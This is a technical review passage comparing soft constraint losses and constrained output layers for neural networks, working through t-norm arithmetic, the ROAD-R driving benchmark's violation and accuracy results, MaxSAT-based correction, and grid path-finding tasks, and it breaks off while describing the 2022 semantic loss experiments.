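# Do logical constraints on neural networks hold under distribution shift? The experimental evidence

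## How soft losses and constrained layers work, and what distribution shift can change

A neural network that assigns several labels to one input can produce impossible combinations. For example, a self-driving car's network may label a single traffic light both red and green. Ordinary training does not rule this out, because it rewards the network for matching examples label by label and includes no rule that two labels exclude each other. A logical constraint, which many authors call a "requirement", adds such a rule. It is a formula over the output labels, such as "not red or not green", that every prediction should satisfy. Research that combines neural networks with such formulas is called neurosymbolic AI.

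Engineers can apply a constraint to a network through a soft loss or a constrained layer. A soft loss adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network's outputs come closer to breaking the rule. It acts only during training and doesn't guarantee that the trained network will obey the rule. A constrained layer comes after the network's last ordinary layer and can return only label combinations that obey the rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places both methods in the middle of a scale of assurance, between networks trained without any requirements and networks that are correct by design. That seems fair as a description of whole systems, but only the constrained layer makes it impossible for an output to break a rule. This difference is clearest under distribution shift.

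Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The best-known comparisons of soft losses with constrained layers, on Oxford driving videos and on grid maps, used in-distribution test data, so they cannot show on their own how either method performs under distribution shift.

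### Labels, thresholds and violations

In multi-label prediction, a network gives every label a number between 0 and 1 and predicts each label whose number exceeds a threshold the user picks. The prediction is therefore a yes or no for every label. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of road-event labels in driving videos, uses constraints written in propositional logic, which combines labels with "and", "or" and "not". Each constraint is a clause, meaning labels or negated labels joined by "or". The rule "if A then B", for example, is written as "not A or B". A prediction is admissible if it satisfies every constraint and a violation if it breaks any of them.

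Suppose a network classifying a traffic light outputs 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green. At a threshold of 0.5, it predicts both labels and violates the rule "not red or not green". At a threshold of 0.75, it predicts only red, which satisfies the rule. Violations therefore depend on both the outputs and the threshold, so a violation rate reported without its threshold means little.

Giunchiglia and colleagues measure violations in three ways: the share of predictions that break at least one constraint (the violation rate), the average number of constraints broken per prediction, and the share of constraints broken at least once in the test data. These measures can differ widely. At a threshold of 1, for example, the network predicts no labels and breaks only 2 of the benchmark's 243 constraints. But those two require something to be present in the box, so every prediction breaks them and the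 violation rate is 100%.

Accuracy can also be measured in several ways, and constraints affect these measures differently. Exact match is the share of predictions with every label right. The Hamming score is the share of individual labels that are right, so a prediction can score well even if its labels make no sense together. Video studies usually report frame mean average precision (f-mAP), which measures how well a system finds objects in single frames and ranks their correct labels above incorrect ones.

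### Soft losses

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, needs a penalty that changes smoothly as the outputs change, but a logical statement is either true or false. The usual solution is to let truth take any value between 0 and 1, compute "and" with a function called a t-norm, and define "not x" as 1 minus x. The other logical operations can be built from these two. For example, "not red or not green" means the same as "not (red and green)", so its degree of truth is 1 minus that of "red and green".

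Three t-norms are standard, and on the example they disagree:

| T-norm | Degree of "red and green" | Value at 0.8 and 0.7 | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | red × green | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Łukasiewicz | red + green − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gödel | the smaller of the two | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The training objective becomes the ordinary task loss plus α times the sum of the constraint penalties, where each penalty is 1 minus the constraint's degree of truth. The weight α sets how heavily training penalizes broken constraints relative to labelling mistakes. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried values of 1, 10 and 100.

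The choice of t-norm determines which outputs the penalty lowers and how fast. Under the Gödel t-norm, only the smaller output, green, affects the penalty, so training lowers only green. The product t-norm lowers both, green slightly faster. The Łukasiewicz penalty lowers both at equal speed and stops once they sum to 1 or less. At that point the outputs can't violate this rule at a threshold of 0.5, but they still can at a lower one. For example, outputs of 0.45 and 0.45 carry no penalty but break the rule at a threshold of 0.4.

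Semantic loss uses probabilities instead of degrees of truth. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's output distribution gives to admissible predictions. The paper treats each output as the probability of its label and assumes the labels are independent. In the example, the probability of red and green together is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, red alone is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, green alone is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and neither is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The last three are admissible and add up to 0.44, so the semantic loss is −log 0.44, about 0.82 with the natural logarithm.

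The product t-norm also gives 0.44, and it always matches the probability behind the semantic loss for a single clause with no repeated labels. With more rules, the two can differ. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object to losses built on degrees of truth because two ways of writing the same formula can yield different losses. For example, if the red-and-green rule is stated twice and the copies are joined with "and", the product t-norm gives 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19, though the rule has not changed. The semantic loss stays at 0.82 because the admissible combinations are the same.

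Summing exactly over the admissible combinations is easy for two labels but infeasible by brute force for 41, which have about two trillion combinations. The standard solution is to compile the formula once into a circuit that multiplies at its "and" gates and adds at its "or" gates. Each evaluation then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but in the worst case the circuit is exponentially large. Some researchers stop the compilation early and use a partial circuit. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) reports that a partial circuit can give nearly the right probability and still reverse the direction of some gradients, which pushes the network away from the rule.

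Even an exact soft loss can be higher for outputs that obey a rule than for outputs that break it. Suppose the rule is that red and green can't both be true, and an output counts as true above 0.5. Red 0.51 with green 0.51 breaks the rule and has a product penalty of 0.26. Red 0.95 with green 0.45 obeys the rule but has a penalty of 0.43, so training will push harder on this pair. A falling constraint loss is therefore weak evidence that the violation rate is falling, and one has to count violations separately.

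A network can also satisfy an "if P then Q" rule by never predicting P. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all training images of the digit 6 and replaced them with the rule "if the image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6". The rule was meant to teach the network to recognise sixes. Existing soft losses instead lowered the predicted probability of the premise for every image, including sixes, so the network satisfied the rule without learning anything from it.

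Under the product t-norm, the penalty for "if P then Q" is P × (1 − Q). With P at 0.6 and Q at 0.3, the penalty is 0.42. Lowering P by 0.1 reduces it to 0.35, while raising Q by 0.1 reduces it only to 0.36. Whenever P and Q sum to less than 1, the loss falls faster if the network lowers P, the premise, than if it raises Q, the conclusion. Li and colleagues counter this with extra variables that track how each example satisfies the rule, and they report 98.8% accuracy on the unlabelled sixes. This matters under distribution shift because a network that complies well on its training data may do so by keeping P low. If unfamiliar images raise P again, there is no reason to expect Q to rise with it.

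### Constrained layers

A constrained layer receives the same 0.8 and 0.7 and has to return something admissible. Three designs show the range.

The simplest constrained layer caps one output by another. Suppose red and green can't both be true, and a network gives red 0.8 and green 0.7. The layer keeps red unchanged and limits green to 1 minus red, so green drops to 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is red alone. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, presents a layer of the same name as a way to make any network compliant by design. This layer also adjusts outputs one after another. As *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes it, the designer first orders the labels. Each clause is then turned into an if-then rule whose conclusion concerns the clause's last label in that order, and the layer corrects the labels in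 turn. The order can change the prediction. If green came first in the capping example, it would stay at 0.7, red would fall to 0.3, and the prediction would be green alone.

A second design, from Giunchiglia and colleagues, assigns a penalty to changing each label and uses a solver to find the prediction that satisfies the constraints with the lowest total penalty. If every change has a penalty of 1, red and green tie. A more refined version sets the penalty for removing a predicted label by multiplying the network's output for that label by the label's average precision, so labels that the network scores highly and usually gets right are harder to overturn. Suppose the two colours have equal precision. The penalties for removing red and green are then proportional to 0.8 and 0.7, so the solver removes green, and the layer resets green's output to 0.499, just under the threshold. If the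 network's precision were much lower for red than for green, the same outputs could lead the solver to remove red instead.

The semantic probabilistic layer, or SPL, works on whole combinations. Ahmed and colleagues multiply the network's probability for each combination by 1 if it satisfies the constraints and by 0 if it does not, then divide by the total that remains:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

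Here q is the network's distribution over label combinations y for the input x, c is the 1-or-0 check, and Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all combinations. In the example Z is 0.44, the number inside the semantic loss. Red and green together gets 0. Red alone gets 0.24 / 0.44 = 0.545, green alone 0.14 / 0.44 = 0.318, and neither 0.06 / 0.44 = 0.136. The layer returns the most probable combination, red alone. (The example treats the two labels as independent to keep the sums short. The published layer can also represent correlations between labels, and Ahmed and colleagues count that among its main advantages.)

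*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a more recent layer that combines features of these designs. The layer goes through the outputs in a fixed order and works out which values the earlier choices still permit. If an output's highest-scoring value is not permitted, the layer makes the smallest change that gives a permitted value the highest score. With red first, green ends up just below one half.

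Developers can use most of these layers in two ways. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), a software package of such layers, lets the user attach one to a finished network whose internals the user can't access, or train the network with the layer in place so that its weights adapt to the corrections. The guarantee is the same either way, but it holds only while the layer is attached. When Konathala and colleagues trained a path-finding network with their layer and then removed it for testing, on maps like those in training, the network produced valid paths about as often as one trained without it.

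### Why the guarantee covers every input

With a threshold of 0.5, the capping layer always satisfies the rule. If red is 0.5 or less, the prediction does not include red. If red is more than 0.5, the layer caps green at 1 minus red, which is less than 0.5, so the prediction does not include green. This holds for any two numbers between 0 and 1, regardless of the image.

The same argument applies generally. A layer is a function from output vectors to admissible predictions, so its prediction is admissible whatever network precedes it and whatever input that network receives. A shift in the data changes which output vectors reach the layer and how often, but it cannot make the layer return an inadmissible prediction. Ahmed and colleagues require every inconsistent labelling to have zero probability for every input. Konathala and colleagues prove compliance for any data point, any model and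 any ordering of the variables, provided that the constraints do not contradict one another. Stoian and colleagues promise compliance "regardless of input".

When a results table shows zero violations for a constrained layer on out-of-distribution data, that result is mathematically guaranteed, and the experiment has at most checked the code. Giunchiglia (2022), in *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, recommends building compliance into the network because testing can uncover faults but cannot show that none remain, and mathematically verifying a finished network tends to become unmanageable as the network grows.

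No comparable theorem exists for a soft loss. Training minimises the average penalty over the training examples. A low average still permits some violations on those examples, and it implies nothing about inputs that the training distribution rarely or never produces. In a new city, a soft-loss model might obey its rules just as well, or it might break them as often as a network trained without the penalty, so its compliance has to be measured there.

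The other thing to measure is accuracy with the layer on. The layer cannot lower exact-match accuracy if the rule is true of the data and the layer leaves predictions that satisfy the rule unchanged. It then alters only predictions that break the rule, and those already had at least one label wrong. All the designs above meet the second condition when added to a trained network that treats its labels independently.

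Label-by-label scores have no such guarantee. Suppose the layer corrects "red and green" to "red alone". If the light is red, the number of correct labels rises from one to two, but if it is green, the number falls from one to zero. Among lights that are one colour or the other, correction therefore raises the Hamming score only if the layer keeps the true colour more than half the time. On familiar data it probably does, since the larger output is usually the better guess. Distribution shift can undermine that assumption, and theorems about admissibility don't establish how well the ranking of red over green will hold up in fog or in a country with unfamiliar signals. Training with the layer in place also changes the weights, which may help or hurt.

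### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee depends on how the prediction is read off. The cheapest-flip layer leaves red at 0.8 and green at 0.499, which is admissible at the threshold of 0.5 that it was built for. If someone later lowers the threshold to 0.4, perhaps to miss fewer lights at night, the model again predicts red and green together. Capping can also fail at thresholds below 0.5. It allows green up to 0.4 when red is at 0.6, so both can pass a threshold of 0.3. SPL's most probable combination is always admissible, but the separate probabilities of red (0.545) and green (0.318) would both pass a threshold of 0.3. Retuning a threshold for new data can therefore bring violations back even when the layer works as designed.

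The layer also has to finish in time. Finding the lowest-penalty admissible prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Giunchiglia and colleagues needed at most a few milliseconds for their driving rules, but exact layers including SPL and CCN+ run out of time on large grid maps and return no prediction.

The third limit matters most for safety. Constraints make a network's outputs consistent with each other but don't tie them any more closely to the world. Suppose a green signal, of a make missing from the training data, is photographed through a wet windscreen. Because the housing is unfamiliar, the network outputs 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green, although the two can't both be lit. Capping with red first, flipping the lower-scoring label and renormalising all return "red alone". The violation rate is now zero, but the car has misread the light. The raw output was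 also wrong, but it included the right answer, and the conflict between the two labels was a visible sign of a problem.

Adding rules reduces the possible errors of this kind but does not eliminate them. The 243 constraints in *ROAD-R* exclude all but about five million of the two trillion possible label combinations, which still leaves millions of ways to mislabel one box in one video frame. Rules can also refer to the input when it is already symbolic. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, restrict a predicted path to roads that exist in the graph the network receives. But no rule of this kind can specify that the lamp in a photograph is green, because the network itself has to recognise the lamp. Similarly, in systems that first infer intermediate facts, known as concepts, such as "the light is red", and then apply a rule to reach a decision such as "stop", the rule can be applied correctly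 to a false concept.

### Kinds of shift

Experiments on constrained networks involve five kinds of distribution shift, and results for one kind need not apply to another.

- A new place: the network learns from driving footage shot in one city and faces another, where the streets, vehicles and signals look different.
- A new genre: a language model trained on newswire has to label sentences from fiction, with other vocabulary and other sentence patterns.
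- Harder instances: the task and its rules are identical but each problem gives less to go on, as in a Sudoku with fewer clues than any in training.
- Perturbed images: the scene is the same, and noise, blur or altered lighting degrades the picture. Footage shot at night has a similar effect without anybody editing it.
- Changed rules: a formula that held throughout the training data is false in the new data.

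Under the first four shifts, the constraints normally remain true, so every violation is a mistake. If a rule changes, the theorem still holds, so the layer keeps enforcing a formula that is no longer true, and the system cannot give any correct answer that conflicts with it.

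## Road-event labels in Oxford driving videos: the ROAD-R benchmark

As far as its published descriptions show, ROAD-R, the benchmark behind the red-and-green example, involves none of these five shifts. Giunchiglia and colleagues built it from 22 videos in the Oxford RobotCar recordings, each about eight minutes long. Their experiments show how often ordinary detectors violate the logical constraints on familiar streets, whether a soft loss reduces the violations, and how much accuracy is lost when the violations are forced to zero.

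### The videos, the labels and the rules

In each frame, annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave every box labels from a list of 41. Ten labels identify the agent (pedestrian, car, bus, traffic light), 19 describe what it is doing (braking, crossing, showing red) and 12 give its location (incoming lane, left pavement, junction). A person walking towards the car might be labelled "pedestrian", "move towards" and "left pavement".

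The 243 constraints take three forms:

- 214 exclusions, each stating that two labels never go together, such as "a car cannot be a bus".
- 27 conditionals, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Eight of them require every agent except a traffic light to have an action.
- Two presence rules. Every box needs at least one agent label, and every agent except a traffic light needs at least one location.

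Packo (2024) points out in a master's thesis, *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, that the exclusions cover every pair of agents, so an admissible box has exactly one agent. Together the rules admit 4,985,868 of the 2^41 possible label sets, or about two in every million.

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, deleted those that followed from others, and then deleted any that the annotators' labels violated anywhere in the dataset. This last step removed some true rules. For example, nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, but they deleted this rule because some boxes had both labels by mistake.

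The surviving rules match the annotations better than they match real traffic. Under one rule, a cyclist cannot brake, presumably because the definition of the "brake" label mentions lit brake lights. Under another, a traffic light cannot be red and amber at once, although British signals show both together just before green. Neither rule does any harm within this dataset because no annotated box contradicts it, but rules chosen this way may not hold for other data.

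### How far the test videos differ from the training videos

Giunchiglia and colleagues do not report which videos they trained and tested on. The clearest statement is in a later paper on the same data, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2023), where Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz trained on the training partition and reported results on the validation partition because the test partition is not public. They don't explain how the videos were assigned to partitions, for instance by date, route or weather.

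All 22 videos come from one recording project in one city, however they were split. Drives through Oxford can differ in light, weather and traffic, but the streets, signals and annotation rules stay the same. This report therefore treats the test as in-distribution, with at most a mild, unmeasured shift between drives. Testing in a new place requires other footage, such as the later ROAD-Waymo dataset.

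Giunchiglia and colleagues checked the rules against the whole dataset, including the test videos, so their filtering also ruled out any shift in which a correct test answer breaks a rule.

### Nine in ten predictions break a rule

Giunchiglia and colleagues first trained six detectors without constraints. All six use the 3D-RetinaNet design, which takes eight consecutive frames and returns boxes with a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 41 labels. The detectors differ in the component that extracts motion from the frames, and each is named after its component (C2D, I3D, RCN, RCLSTM, RCGRU or SlowFast).

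The detectors are not very accurate. Their f-mAP is between 27.57 and 30.78 out of 100 when a predicted box counts as a match if its overlap with the annotated box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. When the overlap must be at least three quarters of that area, f-mAP falls to between 12.66 and 16.64.

At a threshold of 0.1, which gave the lowest violation rates, more than 90% of the detectors' predictions broke at least one constraint. At 0.9, 99% did. Most predictions broke about two constraints. RCGRU broke constraints more often than C2D, even though it is more accurate.

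Giunchiglia told Computer Vision News (2022) that she had expected violations in 15 to 20% of predictions, found them in 89%, and reran the entire pipeline because she couldn't believe it. She added that most researchers write only one or two rules, and that the percentage naturally rises with hundreds of rules. Simple arithmetic also shows this rise. If a prediction had an independent 1% chance of breaking each of 243 rules, 91% of predictions would break at least one, and the average prediction would break 2.4.

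But there's another explanation, which I find more convincing for the higher thresholds.

A detector returns many boxes in which no label scores above the threshold. Such an empty prediction satisfies all 214 exclusions, because it contains no pair of labels, and all 27 conditionals, because none of their "if" parts is true. It breaks only the two presence rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues include these boxes in their violation rate, which is why it reaches 100% at a threshold of 1.

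The violation rate rose with the threshold, which supports the same conclusion. Raising the threshold can only remove labels from a prediction, so it can fix a broken exclusion but cannot break one. If the detector's boxes stay the same, the additional violations must come from the 29 rules that a missing label can break. Scattered, independent errors also fit the results poorly at a threshold of 0.9, because they would have to break about 4.6 rules on average to produce a 99% violation rate, more than twice the reported number.

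At that threshold the rules are also very hard to satisfy. If the network scores "car" above 0.9, it must also score at least one action and at least one location above 0.9. A prediction that scores "car" above 0.9 but the car's lane at only 0.8 breaks a rule.

In one example from Packo's thesis, his detector gave a pedestrian on the left pavement only the label "move away" at a threshold of 0.5. The network ranked the correct agent and location first, but their scores were below the threshold, at 0.48 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "left pavement". The resulting prediction breaks three constraints, which require an agent, a location, and, for "move away", an agent capable of that action.

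Giunchiglia and colleagues don't publish violation counts for each constraint, so the role of empty and half-empty boxes is an inference. The inference is strong at a threshold of 0.9 and weaker at 0.1, where more labels pass and incompatible ones are more likely to appear together. Recounting without the boxes that have no label above the threshold would settle the question. Contradictions do occur, and all six detectors labelled some traffic light both red and green. But many of the predictions that break the rules, over 90% of the total, may be incomplete rather than contradictory, which is a different problem for a car.

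### Soft losses raised accuracy and left the violations

Giunchiglia and colleagues then retrained each detector with the t-norm loss introduced earlier, α · Σᵢ (1 − t(rᵢ)), where t(rᵢ) is the degree of truth of the i-th of the 243 constraints. They tried all three t-norms with weights α of 1, 10 and 100, and reported the best weight for each detector. The best weight was always 10 for the Łukasiewicz loss, and either 1 or 10 for the other two.

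At the half-overlap standard, f-mAP rose in 11 of the 18 combinations of detector and t-norm, fell in six and did not change in one. The Łukasiewicz loss did best, with an average gain of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for the product loss and almost zero for the Gödel loss. With the Gödel loss, results ranged from a gain of 0.60 points for RCN to a drop of 1.21 for RCGRU. At the stricter standard, the product loss did best, while the Łukasiewicz loss raised f-mAP for three detectors and lowered it for three.

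Giunchiglia and colleagues found that none of the losses significantly reduced violations, and the violation rates they plot for RCLSTM stay at 90% or more under all three t-norms. So the soft loss failed to make the models satisfy the constraints even without distribution shift.

They don't explain why, but a possible reason is how each t-norm scores the presence rules. Suppose a network gives each of the ten agent labels a score of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5 it predicts no agent, which breaks the rule that there must be at least one. The Łukasiewicz version of "or" adds the scores up to a maximum of 1, so it treats the rule as completely true and the penalty is zero. The product version gives a truth value of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65, and a penalty of 0.35. The Gödel version takes the largest score, 0.1, and gives a penalty of 0.9. Łukasiewicz, the t-norm with the best accuracy at the half-overlap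 standard, can therefore give no penalty for a clear violation.

The design of the detector may add to the problem. 3D-RetinaNet starts from tens of thousands of preset boxes per frame, called anchors, and most of them contain no road user. The right output for an anchor on empty tarmac is no label, which breaks both presence rules. Stoian and colleagues define their version of the loss as an average over all anchors, so on the empty ones, adding labels lowers the constraint term but raises the ordinary loss.

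Packo took trained detectors and briefly continued their training with the same constraint term added to the loss, but found no significant improvement.

### Correcting predictions with a MaxSAT solver

These experiments use the solver-based constrained layer described earlier, which is added after training. Each correction is a weighted partial MaxSAT problem. The 243 constraints are hard clauses, which the solver must satisfy, and the network's 41 yes-or-no decisions are soft clauses, each weighted by the penalty for reversing it.

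Giunchiglia and colleagues compared three ways of setting the costs:

- Minimal distance: every reversal costs 1, so the solver changes as few labels as possible.
- Average precision: reversing a label costs as much as the detector's average precision on that label.
- Average precision and output: the cost is that precision multiplied by the network's confidence in the decision, which is the score for a predicted label and 1 minus the score for an absent one.

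*2022 Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop Poster* (2022) justifies the second policy on the grounds that it is better to change the labels on which the model makes many mistakes.

The table shows f-mAP without constraints at the half-overlap standard, and the change under four of the methods.

| Detector | No constraints | Łukasiewicz loss | Minimal distance | Precision and output | Łukasiewicz loss plus precision and output |
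|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 0.00 | −0.16 | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| I3D | 30.12 | +0.91 | −0.26 | +0.03 | +1.09 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | +1.00 | −0.22 | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | +1.14 | −0.40 | +0.02 | +1.16 |
| RCN | 29.64 | +1.38 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +1.38 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | −0.32 | −0.28 | +0.07 | −0.23 |

The last three columns have zero violations by construction. The Łukasiewicz loss alone has no such guarantee.

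Minimal distance lowered accuracy for all six detectors, and the published rules suggest one cause. A traffic light needs neither an action nor a location, while any other agent needs both. The smallest repair of an empty box is therefore to label it a traffic light, which takes one reversal, compared with three for a car. A solver that minimises reversals will turn every empty box into a traffic light, with a score just above the threshold. Giunchiglia and colleagues don't discuss this, but many false traffic lights would lower the detector's precision on that label.

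The policy based on precision and output never lowered f-mAP at its best threshold, but it can satisfy the rules by adding wrong labels. When Packo applied the two precision-based policies to the pedestrian's box labelled only "move away", both added "emergency vehicle" and "parking". His detector's average precision was 0% on emergency vehicles and 0.03% on parking, so adding these labels carried the smallest penalty, and no confidence score could outweigh the difference in precision. The corrected box satisfies all 243 rules but describes a pedestrian on the pavement as an emergency vehicle in a parking area.

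f-mAP barely registers this kind of mistake. It averages over labels, and a label with a precision of zero can't sink any lower. A policy that places its forced additions in the detector's worst categories protects the average, whatever it does to the individual box. The absence of a measured loss is therefore weaker evidence of harmless correction than it looks.

To fix this, Packo dropped average precision and used only the network's confidence. Adding "pedestrian" then carries a penalty of 0.52 and "left pavement" 0.75, the lowest among agents and locations, so the correction gives the right answer. He reports that his confidence-based policies consistently outperformed the original ones. His thesis has not been peer reviewed, but the example is enough to show that two layers with the same guarantee can describe the same street very differently.

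The combined models' accuracy gains came mainly from the loss, and their compliance came entirely from the correction. RCN's gain of 1.38 points, the largest at this overlap standard, was the same with the Łukasiewicz loss alone. For the other detectors, adding correction to that loss raised the score by a further 0.02 to 0.29 points. Giunchiglia and colleagues conclude that constraints can always improve a detector and make it compliant. That is true if the best of their nine methods is chosen for each detector, but no single method improved all six detectors at both overlap standards. The two precision-based corrections came closest, but their gains were tiny, and they left RCGRU's score unchanged at the half-overlap standard.

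### How much weight the differences can bear

The experiment favours the constrained models in two ways. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three weights for each soft loss and nine thresholds for each correction and reported the best result, while each unconstrained detector had a single result. They also describe no separate data for choosing the weights and thresholds. Picking the best of several noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when the method has no effect.

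The chosen thresholds also vary without much pattern. Under the precision-and-output policy, they were 0.9 for C2D and SlowFast, 0.7 for RCGRU and RCLSTM, and 0.5 for I3D and RCN. Each corrected detector is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only at its own threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the layer raises the score of any label it adds to 0.901, even if the network's score was 0.02.

The paper reports no repeated runs, which matters more for the losses than for the corrections. A soft loss requires a new training run, and two runs of the same detector can differ by chance. A correction changes the output of an existing network, so its effect on a given set of videos can be measured exactly. The fall under minimal distance is therefore fairly reliable, and it occurred for all six detectors, at both overlap standards, even at the most favourable threshold. The gains of 0 to 0.18 under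 the precision-and-output policy are best read as showing no measurable harm, since a gain of 0.18 averaged over 41 labels could come from one label improving by seven points.

Stoian and colleagues also tested the soft losses on RCGRU, trained on all the labels. They reported changes of +1.03 with Łukasiewicz, −1.23 with Gödel and −0.05 with the product, compared with +1.00, −1.21 and −0.11 originally. If these were independent runs, the effects on this detector are real and owe little to chance. But the results are so close that the two papers may have shared some trained networks. The absolute scores differ by far more. The unconstrained RCGRU scored 33.39 in the later paper, which used the best epoch (pass through the training data), and 30.78 in the earlier one.

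The Łukasiewicz loss probably adds about a point of f-mAP to some of these detectors, and correction seems to lower f-mAP little or not at all if the costs are chosen well.

### Training with fewer labels

Stoian and colleagues first addressed the memory needed to compute a t-norm loss. The standard method builds a three-dimensional array with one entry for every combination of anchor, constraint and label. With 55,000 anchors per frame, ten frames, 200 constraints and 50 labels, each array takes about 20 GiB, and the calculation needs five of them. On a 24 GiB graphics card, the standard method could handle at most 40 constraints.

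Most constraints mention only two labels, so nearly all of those entries are zero. Stoian and colleagues instead store one degree of truth for each anchor and constraint. They go through the labels one at a time and update only the constraints that contain each label. In their example, a network gives "car" 0.1, "moving" 0.7 and "stopped" 0.3. The rules are "if moving, then car" and "not both moving and stopped". They use the Gödel t-norm, under which "or" takes the larger value. Both rules start with a truth of 0. "Car" raises the first to 0.1. "Moving" is negated in both rules, so it contributes 1 − 0.7 and raises both to 0.3. "Stopped" is also negated and raises the second to 0.7. This method gives the same result as the large array, and all 243 constraints fit in the card's memory.

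They then trained RCGRU with different shares of the labelled data:

| Loss | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints (f-mAP) | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | +1.85 | +3.95 | +1.15 | +0.82 | −1.23 |
| Łukasiewicz | +1.75 | +2.32 | +2.51 | +0.32 | +1.03 |
| Product | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.49 | −0.05 |

The rules helped most when labels were scarce, which makes sense because they supply information that the missing labels would have provided. The largest gain, 3.95 points with a fifth of the labels, is well above any in the original experiments. The top row gives a rough idea of the noise. The unconstrained score fell by 0.18 when the share of labels rose from 75% to 100%, although the two runs also used different learning-rate schedules. That drop equals the largest gain from correction in the earlier table.

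A soft constraint loss doesn't require labels, so Stoian and colleagues also applied it to unlabelled video. With 10% of the data labelled and another 10% unlabelled, the first results were mixed, and the score with the Łukasiewicz loss fell from 26.24 to 25.48. They then introduced the constraint loss and the unlabelled video only after a warm-up period. With this change, scores improved for all three losses, and the score with the product loss reached 27.24, 2.75 points above the detector trained without constraints.

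These results show that rules can partly replace labels in training. None of them includes a violation rate, so we can't tell whether the resulting detectors break the rules less often than the earlier ones, which broke them nine times in ten. Training with fewer labels also doesn't test distribution shift, because the test footage still comes from the same Oxford recordings.

### Layers trained with the network

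The MaxSAT correction acts only after training, so the network can't learn from it. CCN+ builds the rules into the output layer from the start. Giunchiglia and colleagues also adapted the standard classification loss to score the corrected outputs, so that the network can learn from the corrections. An earlier version, CCN, handled only rules with at least one positive label, which left out the 214 exclusions in ROAD-R. CCN+ removed this restriction. The team tested CCN+ on 19 datasets, including one for autonomous driving, and reports that it outperformed both ordinary networks and the best existing methods.

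The PiShield paper by Stoian and colleagues reports that CCN+ raised f-mAP on ROAD-R from 0.288 to 0.303, or 1.5 points on the scale used above. That is roughly eight times the best gain from adding a precision-and-output correction afterwards, and unlike a soft loss, CCN+ guarantees compliance. The comparison is loose because the paper gives one aggregate pair of figures, not a result for each detector. Still, it suggests that a constraint layer can improve accuracy on familiar data when the network trains with it, whereas adding the same kind of guarantee after training only avoids lowering accuracy.

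Entrants to a 2023 ROAD-R competition mostly enforced the rules more loosely. According to Packo, one winning team detected the agents first, predicted their actions and locations with a separate video model, and then lowered the scores of actions that broke a rule, which makes violations less likely but doesn't exclude them. Another winning team added the soft loss to a different detector and used it on unlabelled video.

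A constraint layer prevents only the contradictions its rules cover, as an illustration in PiShield shows. In one frame, an unconstrained detector labels a person as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and as moving both towards the car and away from it. A layer built from the 243 constraints rules out the first contradiction but not the second, because Giunchiglia and colleagues had dropped the rule against it when the annotators' mistakes violated it.

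## Valid paths on grid maps: semantic loss against exact layers

Most ROAD-R rules concern two labels at a time, but in path-finding a single rule covers all the labels, because the marked parts of a map must form one route. One wrong label can make the whole output invalid, and there can be so many possible routes that an exact layer is too slow to run.

The usual benchmark takes its maps from the computer game Warcraft II. A network sees an image of a 12×12 grid of terrain tiles and has to mark the route with the lowest total weight from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving up, down, left or right. Konathala and colleagues list the weight of each tile as 0.8 for grass, 1.2 for dirt, 5.3 for forest, 7.7 for mountains and 9.2 for water. The network never receives these weights and learns from images paired with their lowest-weight routes.

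All the experiments below, on maps and on other tasks, use test data from the same source as the training data, so none of them tests distribution shift.

### Why an accurate network can draw a broken path

Ahmed and colleagues have the network give a yes or no for every link between neighbouring tiles, because a set of marked tiles can be ambiguous about the order in which the route visits them. A 3×3 grid has 12 such links:

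```
1 - 2 - 3
|   |   |
4 - 5 - 6
|   |   |
7 - 8 - 9
```

Suppose the shortest route is 1-2-3-6-9. A network that marks all of it except the link from 3 to 6 gets 11 of the 12 links right, a Hamming score of 92%, but its route stops at tile 3. Another network marks 1-4-7-8-9, a valid route that is equally short on uniform terrain but shares no link with 1-2-3-6-9. Its Hamming score is 33%, because it is right only about the four links that neither route uses.

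A 12×12 grid has 264 links, so a network can get one wrong, have a Hamming score of 99.6% and still predict a path that doesn't reach the corner. The Hamming score is therefore a poor guide to whether a path is valid or to its total weight.

### Semantic loss and SPL in 2022

Ahmed and colleagues added the semantic loss and their semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) to the same base network, which for Warcraft was ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They also ran two smaller tasks. In one, the network gets a 4×4 grid with a third of its links removed and has to mark the shortest route between two given points. In the other, it gets a person's ranking of six types of sushi and has to rank the remaining four. A valid output for this task is a ranking without ties or gaps.

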